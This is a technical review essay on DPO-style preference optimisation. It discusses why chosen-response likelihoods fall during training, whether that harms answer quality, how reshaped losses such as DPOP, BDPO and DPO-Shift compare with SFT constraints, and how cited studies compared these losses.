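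The argument is weaker when the chosen likelihood falls in a model that skipped SFT and learned from other sources' responses. In that case, a negative average level means that the model imitates the chosen responses worse than it did before preference training. The argument therefore cannot explain the drops that Razin and colleagues found when training on a single prompt without SFT. Those drops need another explanation, such as the geometry of the embeddings.

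*From r to Q* warns that DPO lowers the likelihood of all the data "in favor of extrapolated responses", which could cause overfitting.

### When a chosen response should lose probability

A falling chosen likelihood is sometimes an improvement. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) imagine a model whose answers usually score 9 out of 10, trained on pairs in which the chosen response scores 8 and the rejected one 6. Making the chosen response more likely could make this model worse. They estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, so anyone who trains that model on the dataset faces this problem.

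The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective can also give a chosen answer less probability than the reference does. Suppose the reference gives probability 0.50 to answers scoring 9, 0.25 to a chosen answer scoring 8, and 0.25 to a rejected answer scoring 6. With the score as the reward and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives them 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02. The chosen answer loses two fifths of its probability, while the average score rises from 8.0 to 8.8. The optimal policy lowers a response's probability whenever its reward is below $\beta\log Z$, which is 8.5 here. That threshold is never below the reference's average reward, so even a slightly better than average response may lose probability.

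D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore propose two losses. One raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, while the other lowers both but widens the gap between them. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts, and one of the two losses did best on each dataset. An SFT term always pushes the chosen response's likelihood up, so it cannot offer this choice.

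*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a related rule for a single DPO step. A response gains probability if its true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the chance the current model implies, and loses probability if it is lower. At the start of training, the model implies a 50% chance for each response in a pair, so a response that usually loses should lose probability, even if it won the one comparison in the dataset. But a dataset with one label per pair records that response as a certain winner, so this correction probably explains little of the decline in practice.

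### One wording among many

The probability of one long response is a weak measure of quality because it depends on the exact wording. A good answer can usually be phrased in a huge number of ways, so the model can become more likely to give good advice while becoming less likely to give it in the dataset's wording.

Suppose every answer to the medicine question has 20 places where either of two wordings would do. The good advice then has $2^{20}$, or about a million, versions, and so does the bad advice. The reference model gives each wording a probability of 50%. After training, the model gives one of the two wordings in each place a probability of 80%. The chosen text has the more likely wording in 10 of the 20 places in Run D and in all 20 in Run E. The rejected text, which is one version of the bad advice, has the more likely wording in 10 places in both runs.

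| | Reference | Run D | Run E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice, all wordings | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Bad advice, all wordings | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Level of the chosen text | 0 | −4.06 | +8.71 |
| Margin | 0 | 1.79 | 12.61 |
| DPO loss, $\beta=1$ | 0.69 | 0.15 | almost 0 |

In Run D the chosen text becomes 58 times less likely, but the model now gives good advice 90% of the time. In Run E the chosen text becomes about 6,000 times more likely, but the model gives bad advice 70% of the time. Run E has the higher chosen likelihood, the larger margin and the lower loss.

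Researchers have looked for this effect by tracking paraphrases. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) cites earlier work on the squeezing effect in which none of the tracked responses similar to the chosen or rejected one gained probability during DPO. This is evidence against the paraphrase argument, but it isn't conclusive. In Run D, 87% of the wordings of the good advice lose probability even though their combined probability rises by half, because the gains go to the few wordings that mostly match the model's highest-probability choices. Tracking only a handful of paraphrases could easily miss those few.

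A more serious objection is that the probability lost by chosen responses may go to a few outputs that are not good answers. In the DPO run by Mouiche and Bahi, the model's most likely output gained probability. If that output is a good answer, the shift does little harm beyond making the model less varied. But *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links the squeezing effect to a "repeater phenomenon", in which the model's text becomes repetitive.

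*Rethinking DPO* argues that when the total probability of the chosen and rejected responses falls, the lost probability moves to out-of-distribution responses. The paper reports measuring such a shift, but this need not happen in general. The probability could also move to paraphrases of the chosen response, many of which are ordinary text.

### Chosen likelihood and answer quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested the expected-decline argument. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. As the held-out chosen responses lost probability, the win rate first rose and then fell.

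They conclude that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are "even necessary for improvement". The first claim follows from the results, but the second is too strong. After SFT on the chosen responses, their average likelihood mostly measures how far the model has moved from the reference, and the model cannot improve without moving. None of their losses was designed to keep the chosen responses probable while the model moved, so the experiment cannot show whether the fall was necessary.

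The decline can also begin early. In many runs with a weak KL constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter model did best after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse as it moved further from the reference. IPO was less prone to this than DPO or SLiC.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in larger models. They trained Cohere's 7-billion and 35-billion-parameter Command R models on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of over 100,000 pairs, using six settings each of DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. They used a reward model to compare the answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models, and converted the difference in reward into a probability of winning.

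The best results usually came when the chosen responses had a middling likelihood, rather than the highest likelihood or the widest gap from the rejected responses. A curve with one bend fitted win probability against chosen likelihood better than a straight line did, with about 24% less error for the smaller model and 26% less for the larger one. Allowing a bend can never worsen the fit, but an improvement of that size suggests that the bend is real.

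On two sets of trivia-style factual questions, however, models that gave the chosen responses a higher likelihood also answered more accurately. Shi and colleagues suggest that a high likelihood helps a model recall facts, while a slightly lower one makes its answers more varied and helps with open-ended prompts. No single likelihood is therefore ideal for both purposes.

These results are mostly correlations across runs that differ in $\beta$, learning rate and training length, any of which could affect both the likelihood and the answers. The closest thing to an intervention was adding an SFT term to DPO with four different coefficients. The win probability barely changed when the term had little effect on the chosen likelihood, and the answers sometimes got worse when the term raised it.

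Later work also gives mixed results. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tested N-DPO, a variant meant to reduce displacement, on the expectation that smaller shifts in probability would preserve the model's general abilities. With OLMo-7B-SFT, N-DPO improved both benchmark scores and answer quality over DPO. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, it also improved answer quality, but the benchmark results included a small drop.

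Some of the clearest cases of harm come from reasoning tasks. In *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models* (2024), small models did worse after DPO than after SFT in every case, and their correct solutions lost probability. The paper attributes the worse results directly to this fall. Its own method raised the probability of correct solutions and did better, but it also used a different loss, ORPO, which includes supervised training on the chosen response, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the fall.

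Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that mathematics might be more vulnerable because only a few responses are correct, so displaced probability is more likely to go to a wrong one. This is true of final answers, but a correct solution can take many forms. Plain DPO's gain on GSM8K also showed that a fall in chosen likelihood on reasoning data is not always harmful.

Long training is riskier. In the four-epoch runs by Pipano and colleagues, many chosen summaries had lost a great deal of probability after one epoch of DPO, but the win rate dropped below 50% only later. A fall in chosen likelihood can therefore be harmless early in a run and harmful later.

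### Losing a skill while the chosen responses hold steady

If chosen likelihood is a poor guide to quality, a model should also be able to get worse while its chosen responses stay probable. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports such a case. The study trained Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA, using DPO on per-token log-probabilities and an SFT term with coefficient 0.5. Of the 647 preference pairs, all about company filings, 447 set a detailed answer against a shortened one without its figures and dates. The other 200 set a correct tool call against one that named the wrong tool.

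After 180 steps, the chosen responses were 0.05 nats per token above the reference and the rejected ones were 14.2 below it, so nearly all of the margin came from the rejected responses. Yuan tested the models on three tasks of 160 items each and averaged the results over eight random seeds. The last column gives the change in the correct answer's log-probability, in nats per token.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in correct answer |
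|---|---|---|---|
| Extract a company, section and date | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call in JSON | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Assign a query to one of five labels | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

Scores on the labelling task fell by 30 points on average and by at least 16 in every run. By the end, the models gave an invented label for 10.6% of queries and the wrong one of the five real labels for another 25.8%. Nearly 9 points of the drop had occurred by step 20, when the margin was still small.

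The preference data contained no labelling examples, so the SFT term never acted directly on the labelling answers. Those answers also had a very different format from the long chosen responses, which may have made them vulnerable. But the extraction task also had no training pairs, and its performance barely fell. Yuan had only three tasks to compare, so does not claim to have found the cause.

The study has no run without the SFT term, so we can't tell whether the term limited the damage, made no difference, or added to it by pulling the model toward long prose. We also can't tell whether a fall in chosen likelihood is harmful, because it hardly fell in this study. But a developer who watched only the chosen log-probabilities would have missed a serious loss of ability.

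The extraction results support the view that a correct text can lose probability without the model becoming less capable. Partway through training, only 61.6% of the answers matched the expected text exactly, but 98.8% were correct once Yuan counted forms such as "Item 1" and "1" as the same, so most of the mismatches were only differences in wording.

On the JSON task, the correct answer's average token probability fell to about a third of what it was, but accuracy dropped by less than 4 points. The models always output the most likely next token, so a correct token can lose much of its probability and still be the most likely. The comparison is rough because Yuan measured these probabilities on the full-precision model and accuracy on a compressed version, where the correct answers lost less probability.

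### Measurements that separate harmless from harmful falls

The most direct measurement is the share of generated answers that are good. Developers can sample several answers to each prompt before and after training, then have people or a judge model sort them into good and bad. In the medicine example, 30% of the answers in Run B and 57.5% in Run C give dangerous advice, and 50 samples from each would usually reveal the difference. The refusal rates that Razin and colleagues measured are also shares of generated answers.

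Sampling is less useful for rare failures. A harmful answer with a probability of one in a thousand would probably not appear in 50 samples, even if training had made it a hundred times more likely. For such failures, developers can write harmful answers in advance and track their log-probabilities. They need several wordings of each answer, because the log-probability of a single harmful text is as unreliable an indicator as that of a single chosen response.

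Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that require less computation, both based on the model's ten most likely next tokens. One is a reversal in entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across those tokens. Suppose a token from the chosen response starts at 0.8 and an alternative at 0.2. As the chosen token's probability falls, the entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1 bit, when the two are equally likely, then falls as the alternative becomes more likely. In their DPO and IPO runs, the reversal often coincided with the peak in win probability.

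The other sign is a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability, which means the model is choosing unlikely tokens more often. Under the hinge loss, where the entropy kept rising, this drop accompanied worse answers. A developer can use both signs to decide when to stop training and inspect the outputs, but neither depends on what the tokens mean. For example, the entropy over the four medicine answers is the same in Runs B and C, because the two runs have the same probabilities in a different order.

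Yuan's results are another reason to test skills that the preference data do not cover. To find out whether the fall itself causes harm, researchers would need to train two models on the same pairs, keep both equally far from the reference model, and prevent the chosen log-probabilities from falling in only one of them. If the model with the falling log-probabilities answered just as well, including on prompts where a wrong answer is dangerous, the fall would have been harmless in that setting.

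## Whether a successful reshaped loss contains a hidden constraint

When developers need to prevent a fall in chosen likelihood, they can reshape the loss or add a constraint, but the two approaches may be more similar than they look. BDPO and DIL-BCE add no likelihood term, yet both limit how much probability the chosen response can lose. We can check whether they contain such a term implicitly by separating a loss's effect on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses from its effect on the level of their likelihoods.

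### Splitting a loss into margin and level

If $m$ is the margin and $v$ is the level, the rejected log-ratio is $v-m$, so any loss on a pair's two log-probabilities is a function of $m$ and $v$. A loss that ignores $v$ leaves the level unconstrained, while one that decreases as $v$ rises at a fixed margin acts partly as a likelihood term. Policies A and B in the medicine example have the same margin, so any difference between their losses comes from the level.

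The same split works for the gradient. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write every update as a weighted difference of the two scores, $d_w s_w - d_l s_l$. Adding and subtracting $d_l s_w$ gives

$$d_w s_w - d_l s_l = d_l\,(s_w - s_l) + (d_w - d_l)\,s_w .$$

The first part is DPO's direction, which widens the margin. The second is the update from an SFT term with coefficient $d_w - d_l$. So at each step, every pair loss acts like a margin loss plus an SFT term with this "hidden coefficient", which may be zero or negative.

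The hidden coefficient is always zero for DPO and IPO. For CPO and SLiC-HF, it is the constant $\lambda$ that appears explicitly in the loss. SimPO divides each log-probability by response length, so the sign of its coefficient depends on the data. The coefficient is positive if the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 200, and negative if the lengths are reversed.

### Why a loss must favour the level or stop

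On a single pair, equal weights lower the chosen response's probability when $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle > \|s_w\|^2$. Suppose that this holds and that some other loss, with $d_l>0$, keeps the chosen response from falling. Then

$$d_w\|s_w\|^2 \;\ge\; d_l\langle s_w,s_l\rangle \;>\; d_l\|s_w\|^2,$$

so $d_w$ must be larger than $d_l$. Wherever DPO would lower the chosen response, a pair loss can prevent this only by including the equivalent of an SFT term or by no longer pushing the rejected response down.

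This supports the view that a successful reshaped loss contains a hidden constraint. But adding an SFT term to DPO changes only the weight on the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, so by the same identity we could just as well call the term a reweighting.

A positive hidden coefficient isn't always enough to keep the chosen response from losing probability. For the pair whose rejected score has length 1.5, the incentive ratio must be at least 1.2, so the hidden coefficient must be at least a fifth of the weight on the rejected response. The same threshold applies to an SFT term and a reshaped loss. This argument, like the band of safe ratios, applies to only one pair at one moment.

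### DPO-Shift and DPOP in the same form

*DPO-Shift* multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a weight, here called $k$. Leaving out $\beta$, the expression inside its sigmoid is

$$v - k(v-m) = k\,m + (1-k)\,v .$$

So DPO-Shift rewards the level directly whenever $k$ is below 1. DPOP's expression is

$$m - \lambda\max(0,-v),$$

which contains the level only when the chosen response has lost probability. In that region it equals $m+\lambda v$, which is DPO-Shift's expression with $k = 1/(1+\lambda)$, multiplied by $1+\lambda$.

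The usual settings constrain the chosen response to very different degrees. *Rethinking DPO* gives $\lambda=5$ as the original setting for DPOP, which corresponds to $k=1/6$. At a margin of 10 nats, the chosen response can lose 2 nats before the loss on that pair exceeds its starting value. Under DPO-Shift with $k=0.95$, it can lose 190 nats at the same margin. Chosen responses lost far less than this in some DPO-Shift training runs, so the benefit there came from the direction of the updates rather than from any useful limit in the loss.

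The two methods also differ when the chosen response has kept its probability, because DPOP's hidden coefficient is then zero and it behaves like DPO. *Rethinking DPO* shows this with a small network and four prompts, each with four possible answers, two of which never appear in the preference data. DPOP drove the probability of the rejected answers toward zero but did little to raise that of the chosen ones, and for one prompt the chosen answer kept almost exactly its reference probability. Some of the unseen answers gained probability instead. BDPO and DPO with an SFT term raised the probability of the chosen answers.

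### When the pressure fades

The table gives the hidden coefficient for several losses in the medicine example, with $\beta=1$. In the last column, the chosen answer stays at 0.04, as in Policy B, while the rejected answer falls to one in a million.

| Loss | Reference | Policy A | Policy B | Policy B, rejected at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO with SFT term, $\lambda=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
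| DPO with MDPO's anchor | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| DPO-Shift, $k=0.5$ | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| DPOP, $\lambda=1$ | 0 to 0.50 | 0 | 0.71 | almost 0 |
| BDPO, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DIL-BCE | 0 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| χPO | 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 | almost 0 |
| SquaredPO | 0 | −0.26 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

(DPOP has two values at the reference because its penalty switches on exactly there.)

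At Policy B, DPO-Shift and DPOP strongly push up the chosen answer's probability. This push nearly disappears once the rejected answer's probability has fallen far enough, even though the chosen answer is still at a tenth of its original probability, because their level terms are inside the sigmoid, which flattens as the margin grows. The margin does not affect a separate SFT term.

A term inside the sigmoid does not always fade like this. BDPO limits how much the rejected response can contribute to the margin, so its sigmoid cannot flatten until the chosen response recovers. A separate term can also weaken, as MDPO's anchor does when the chosen response's probability rises. The important difference is whether a large margin can remove the pressure to raise that probability.

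Fading does not harm the pair itself, because DPO-Shift's weights on the two responses shrink together and their ratio stays at $1/k$ throughout training. But updates from other pairs may lower a chosen response's probability long after its own margin has become large. An SFT term resists that drift, while DPO-Shift barely does. The SFT term also keeps pushing the probability up even when no other update would lower it.

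*Rethinking DPO* points out that with the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and an SFT coefficient of 1, the SFT term adds at least ten times as much weight to the chosen response as DPO does. This is true if the SFT term uses the log-probability of the whole response. If the log-probability is divided by the response's length, as Pang and colleagues do, the SFT term can contribute less than DPO early in training.

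### Saturation and rescaled gradients

SquaredPO does not fit the idea of a hidden likelihood term. For any f-DPO loss, with $t$ for the fraction of its reference probability that a response has kept, the hidden coefficient has the same sign as

$$t_w f''(t_w) - t_l f''(t_l).$$

For SquaredPO, this difference is negative once the pair is in the right order, unless both responses have become several times more probable. The loss then favours a lower level at a given margin, whereas a likelihood term favours a higher one. SquaredPO still limits drift because it saturates early.

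Reward calibration fits the identity but not the idea of a loss with two parts. For DPO, its hidden coefficient is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\left(\sqrt{r^*}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{r^*}}\right),$$

where $r^*$ is the target incentive ratio, the length of the rejected score divided by the length of the chosen one. With $\beta=1$ and a rejected score 1.5 times as long as the chosen one, the coefficient starts at 0.20. If the chosen score is 1.5 times as long instead, it starts at −0.20, because calibration also tries to stop the rejected response from rising.

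No fixed function of the two log-probabilities has this gradient unless $r^*=1$. For such a function to exist, a small change in the rejected log-ratio would have to change $d_w$ by as much as the same change in the chosen log-ratio changes $d_l$, with the opposite sign. This holds in plain DPO, but calibration multiplies one of these effects by $\sqrt{r^*}$ and divides the other by it, so their sizes no longer match.

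BDPO's guarantee works because a low enough loss rules out a large fall in the chosen response's probability. Reward calibration, as Chen and colleagues describe it, leaves DPO's loss value unchanged, so a developer has to monitor the log-probabilities directly to detect such a fall. Gated DPO and ACPO have the same problem because the optimiser treats their gates as constants.

### What each side can reply

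Proponents of reshaping can accept the identity and still prefer their approach. Pipano and colleagues prefer a loss derived from theory to one with an extra coefficient. They apply this argument even to β-DPO and ε-DPO, which also adapt $\beta$ to each example but introduce another hyperparameter.

Adding an SFT term to DPO can cause problems if its coefficient is too small or too large. *Rethinking DPO* plots the combined loss for a chosen answer with a starting probability of 0.4 and a rejected one with a starting probability of 0.1. With SFT coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1, the plot looks like that of plain DPO. At 1, the loss favours raising the chosen answer's probability, and at 10, it pulls the model far from the reference.

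But a derivation still involves choosing the hidden coefficient, because picking $f$ fixes it at every point. The value of $\beta$ determines when training on a pair stops. SquaredPO usefully has one fewer number to tune, but its derivation doesn't show that its shape or stopping point suits a particular dataset.

The best reply from those who favor an explicit constraint is that reshaping the loss can't control how probability is distributed among responses outside the pair. The gradient of a KL penalty on the whole distribution includes the scores of those responses, which no choice of $d_w$ and $d_l$ can supply. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected medicine answers 0.20 each, the same advice in other words 0.50, and the opposite advice 0.10. Training lowers the pair to 0.10 and 0.025, which frees 0.275. Every pair loss has the same value wherever that probability goes,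 but RLHF's KL penalty, before scaling by $\beta$, is 0.22 if it all goes to the same advice and 0.37 if it all goes to the opposite advice.

Pipano and colleagues concede much of this. They call the truncated problem, which also leads to the f-DPO loss, "conceptually problematic". They show that, for convex $f$, its solutions give zero probability to all unseen responses except the highest-reward ones among them. The solutions may divide the remaining probability among those responses in any way, regardless of their probability under the reference model.

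However, the objection also applies to most explicit constraints. SFT terms, MDPO's anchor and the C2-DPO penalty use only the two responses in the pair, as does PRO when a prompt has one pair. Guo and colleagues prove that one version of PRO has the same gradient as DPO with extra comparisons, in which each labelled response ties with the hyper response (all unseen responses merged into one). A method designed to restore DPO's missing regulariser can therefore amount to ordinary DPO on more comparisons.

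Guo and colleagues consider PRO's inability to distinguish between unseen responses a minor drawback, because at the optimum the total probability of these responses is fixed and nearly all of them start out extremely improbable. But the fixed total offers little protection for long texts, because unseen responses together already have a probability of almost one. A single bad response could become vastly more probable at the expense of the others without changing that total.

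*Rethinking DPO* has the same limit in measuring the shift toward unseen responses, because it tracks only the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses. That probability fell under DPO and stayed high under BDPO.

A full KL penalty is also limited because it depends on an answer's probability under the reference model, not on whether the answer is good. In the original four-answer example, the same advice in other words and the opposite advice both start at a probability of 0.30, and the KL penalty is the same in Run B as in Run C. The penalty helps only if the reference model already gives good answers more probability than bad ones.

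### What is verbal and what experiments could settle

Part of this dispute is only about words. DIL-BCE's term for the chosen response, $\log(1+e^{-v})$, is MDPO's anchor with $\beta=1$ and no offset. It looks like an added constraint in MDPO but is half of the preference loss in DIL-BCE. Similarly, training is the same whether DPO-Shift's $(1-k)v$ is called a weight or a constraint.

To test whether persistent pressure helps, researchers could train one model with a constant SFT coefficient and another whose coefficient has the same average but shrinks as each pair's margin grows. If updates on other pairs cause much of the late decline in chosen responses' probability, chosen responses from pairs learned early should lose less probability in the first model.

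A similar test could isolate saturation by running DPO but dropping each pair once its margin reaches the point where SquaredPO would stop increasing it. If the chosen responses then keep as much probability as they do under SquaredPO, stopping accounts for the benefit. If they still keep more under SquaredPO, its stronger correction of wrongly ordered pairs is a likely reason.

To test the effect on unseen responses, one could compare two models with similar chosen and rejected log-probabilities, only one of which was trained with a KL penalty estimated from sampled answers. Unsafe requests would be a good test because a judge can sort the answers into refusals and non-refusals. If both models refuse equally often, the KL penalty's wider coverage made no practical difference on those requests. If the penalised model refuses more often, the penalty has improved behaviour that a loss computed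 only on the chosen and rejected responses cannot specify.

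## Reshaped and constrained losses compared on the same data

Several studies have trained the same model on the same preference pairs with both reshaped and constrained losses. A fair comparison would also tune each loss equally, repeat the runs with different random seeds, and report both the chosen responses' log-probability and the quality of the model's answers. None of these studies does all of that.

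### Twenty losses on grade-school mathematics

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) contains the largest comparison. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on GSM8K problems with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each. The preference pairs came from self-play on the training problems. All runs used the same code, data and optimiser, and each variant kept its default settings. The table gives test accuracy for DPO and eight of the variants.

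| Loss | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16 | 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.43 | 1.57 | +1.67 | 0.219 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.621 |
| Hinge loss | 49.87 | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.945 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
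| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

ORPO, DPOP, Cal-DPO and CPO all contain a term that counters a drop in the chosen response's probability, and all four scored above DPO. But so did IPO, which depends only on the margin. SFT on the dataset's own solutions reached 54.36% over three seeds, more than any of the 20 preference losses. The four constrained losses may therefore have done well because imitating worked solutions helps on this test, whether or not it prevents displacement. Li did not report chosen log-probabilities, so we can't check whether these losses prevented displacement. Cal-DPO's training was unstable, with final losses between 10 and 45, so its score is a poor test of its constraint.

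SimPO's result is probably due in large part to its settings. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, so SimPO reaches its target only when the average log-probability per token is 5 nats higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, a factor of 148 in probability per token. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* tuned SimPO on three larger models and chose targets between 0.4 and 1.6 nats.

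### What five seeds can establish

Testing 19 variants makes it more likely that one will appear to beat DPO by chance, so Li applied a Bonferroni correction. This divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.0026. No variant beat DPO by that standard, and Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

A strict threshold reduces false positives but makes real differences easier to miss. DPOP led DPO by 3.85 points, but given how much both varied between seeds, it would have needed a lead of about 5.7 points to pass. Without the correction, the 95% confidence interval for its lead runs from about 0.8 to 6.9 points, so DPOP's true advantage could be negligible or large.

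Li states that the design had 80% power to detect a difference of 1 point, but the reported standard deviations contradict this. If a variant's results varied as much as DPO's and the variant was truly 1 point better, the corrected test would detect the difference less than 1% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true difference would have to be nearly 8 points.

Showing that two losses are equally good requires a different test. Yuan's study of DPO with an SFT term set a margin of 5 points in advance and counted a score as unchanged only if the confidence intervals for the change stayed inside that margin. A 3.5-point drop on the JSON task failed this test because one of the intervals extended beyond the margin.

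If we apply the same margin to Li's seed-to-seed variation, the hinge loss is equivalent to DPO (90% interval −2.7 to +2.9 points), but DPOP is not (+1.4 to +6.3). Li claims that the choice of loss function matters by only about 1 point. No variant could pass an equivalence test with a 1-point margin, because DPO's own variation makes every interval extend at least 1.9 points on either side of its center.

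The seeds may not have been independent either. A bug gave the supervised runs the same data order for every seed, and 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same loss in all five runs. Every variant's accuracy still varied between seeds. The source of this variation is unclear, because the models always output their most likely token, so identical training should have produced identical answers. Li fixed the bug and retrained five of the methods with three seeds each. Their ranking did not change, but the five did not include DPOP, Cal-DPO, ORPO or CPO.

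### Rankings at other model sizes

Li also trained models of other sizes with SFT and four preference losses. The table gives their GSM8K accuracy. Strict marking requires the expected answer format, while flexible marking extracts the number from the text.

| Method | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33.97 | 54.36 | 18.35 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
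| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| IPO | 34.50 | 52.24 | not run | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 33.81 | 51.15 | 15.31 | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 85.82 | 80.97 |

SimPO scores lowest at the three smaller sizes and highest at 7 billion parameters. Li describes this as a complete reversal caused by scale. But SimPO's lead disappears under flexible marking, where DPO comes first and SimPO beats only SFT. Format matters even more at 3 billion parameters, where the model scored 10.69% under strict marking and 62.93% under flexible marking before any of this training.

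IPO also lost its advantage at the larger size, beating DPO by 3.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters but trailing it by 2.5 at 7 billion. DPOP's lead might disappear in the same way, but Li did not test any of the constrained preference losses at other sizes. Differences between methods were also very small on tests other than GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a set of competition problems.

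### Bounded DPO against two constraints

*Rethinking DPO* compares BDPO, which limits how much the rejected response can lower the loss, with DPOP and DPO+NLL. In the 100-epoch experiment, all three raised the probability of the chosen responses. DPO+NLL pushed that probability toward 1 and the probability of the rejected responses toward 0, while BDPO and DPOP changed both much less.

The paper prints these models' answers to one question, "find $X$ if $X^2+3=12$". DPO+NLL produced a long string of meaningless fractions, and plain DPO kept repeating the same equation. DPOP gave a fluent but wrong answer, 0.8, and BDPO reached 3 and −3 after a muddled step. One prompt is little evidence, but it shows that an SFT term can keep the chosen responses highly probable in a model that no longer answers sensibly.

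The benchmark scores come from separate, more ordinary runs, in which the models trained for up to three epochs on UltraFeedback or one epoch on UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset. IFEval uses 541 prompts to test whether a model follows instructions.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
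| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO has the best score in every column, so this comparison favours a reshaped loss over both constraints. However, its lead over the next-best loss is always less than one point. The limited number of test questions alone gives a sampling error of more than one point, and each configuration had only one run.

Tuning may also have favoured BDPO. Each loss used the better of two learning rates, but the paper reports a coefficient sweep only for BDPO. That sweep used the same two benchmarks and found the published value of 0.5 best. DPO+NLL kept a coefficient of 1, which the paper itself criticises for letting the likelihood term dominate. With a smaller coefficient, DPO+NLL might have matched BDPO.

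The likelihood curves and the benchmark scores also come from different models. The runs that produced the curves used 1% of the data and a learning rate at least 50 times as high. We therefore don't know whether DPO lowered the probability of the chosen responses in the runs that produced the scores.

### A penalty on the pair's total probability

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (July 2026) adds a regulariser to DPO and to SimPO. Write $\bar\pi(y)$ for the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a response. The penalty is

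$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2.$$

If both responses start with an average token probability of 0.4 and the rejected response's average falls to 0.1, the penalty is zero only if the chosen response's average rises to 0.7. When each answer in the medicine example is treated as one token, the penalty equals C2-DPO's with the identity function, so it is close to zero for Policy A and large for Policy B.

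The new losses are N-DPO, which also divides DPO's log-ratios by response length, and N-SimPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, then the average change on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. All the models were trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.17 | 18.84 | 4.50 |
| DPO | 23.66 / −2.80 | 21.72 / −3.25 | 8.96 / −1.58 |
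| N-DPO | 25.48 / −0.98 | 24.97 / +3.04 | 9.88 / +0.72 |
| SimPO | 26.34 / −3.27 | 26.74 / +1.14 | 5.15 / −0.73 |
| N-SimPO | 26.05 / −3.41 | 25.54 / +3.69 | 8.70 / −4.81 |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.11 / +3.88 | 4.12 / +0.53 | 2.69 / −4.89 |
| DPOP | 18.22 / +0.81 | 15.92 / +1.38 | 4.42 / +1.28 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures with all three models. The regulariser helped SimPO less. It raised the win rate only on OLMo and improved results on the other tests only on Llama.

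There is reason to doubt the low scores for DPO with an SFT term. On Llama, the trained model gave the chosen response a higher reward than the rejected one in only 37.7% of UltraFeedback test pairs, which is worse than guessing. An appendix reports a 93.5% win rate for the same method on the older AlpacaEval 1, while the main results report 76.4%. The paper lists the settings tried for DPO, SimPO and their new versions, but gives no ranges for the SFT term or DPOP. This comparison therefore doesn't show that conserving the pair's total probability works better than an SFT term.

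On Llama, the chosen responses lost probability under DPO and roughly kept it under N-DPO. N-SimPO left the chosen responses about as probable as SimPO did, but made the rejected ones much less probable. The regulariser alone is unlikely to have caused this drop, since it raises the probability of both responses when their total has fallen. N-SimPO also used a larger target margin than SimPO and about three times the learning rate.

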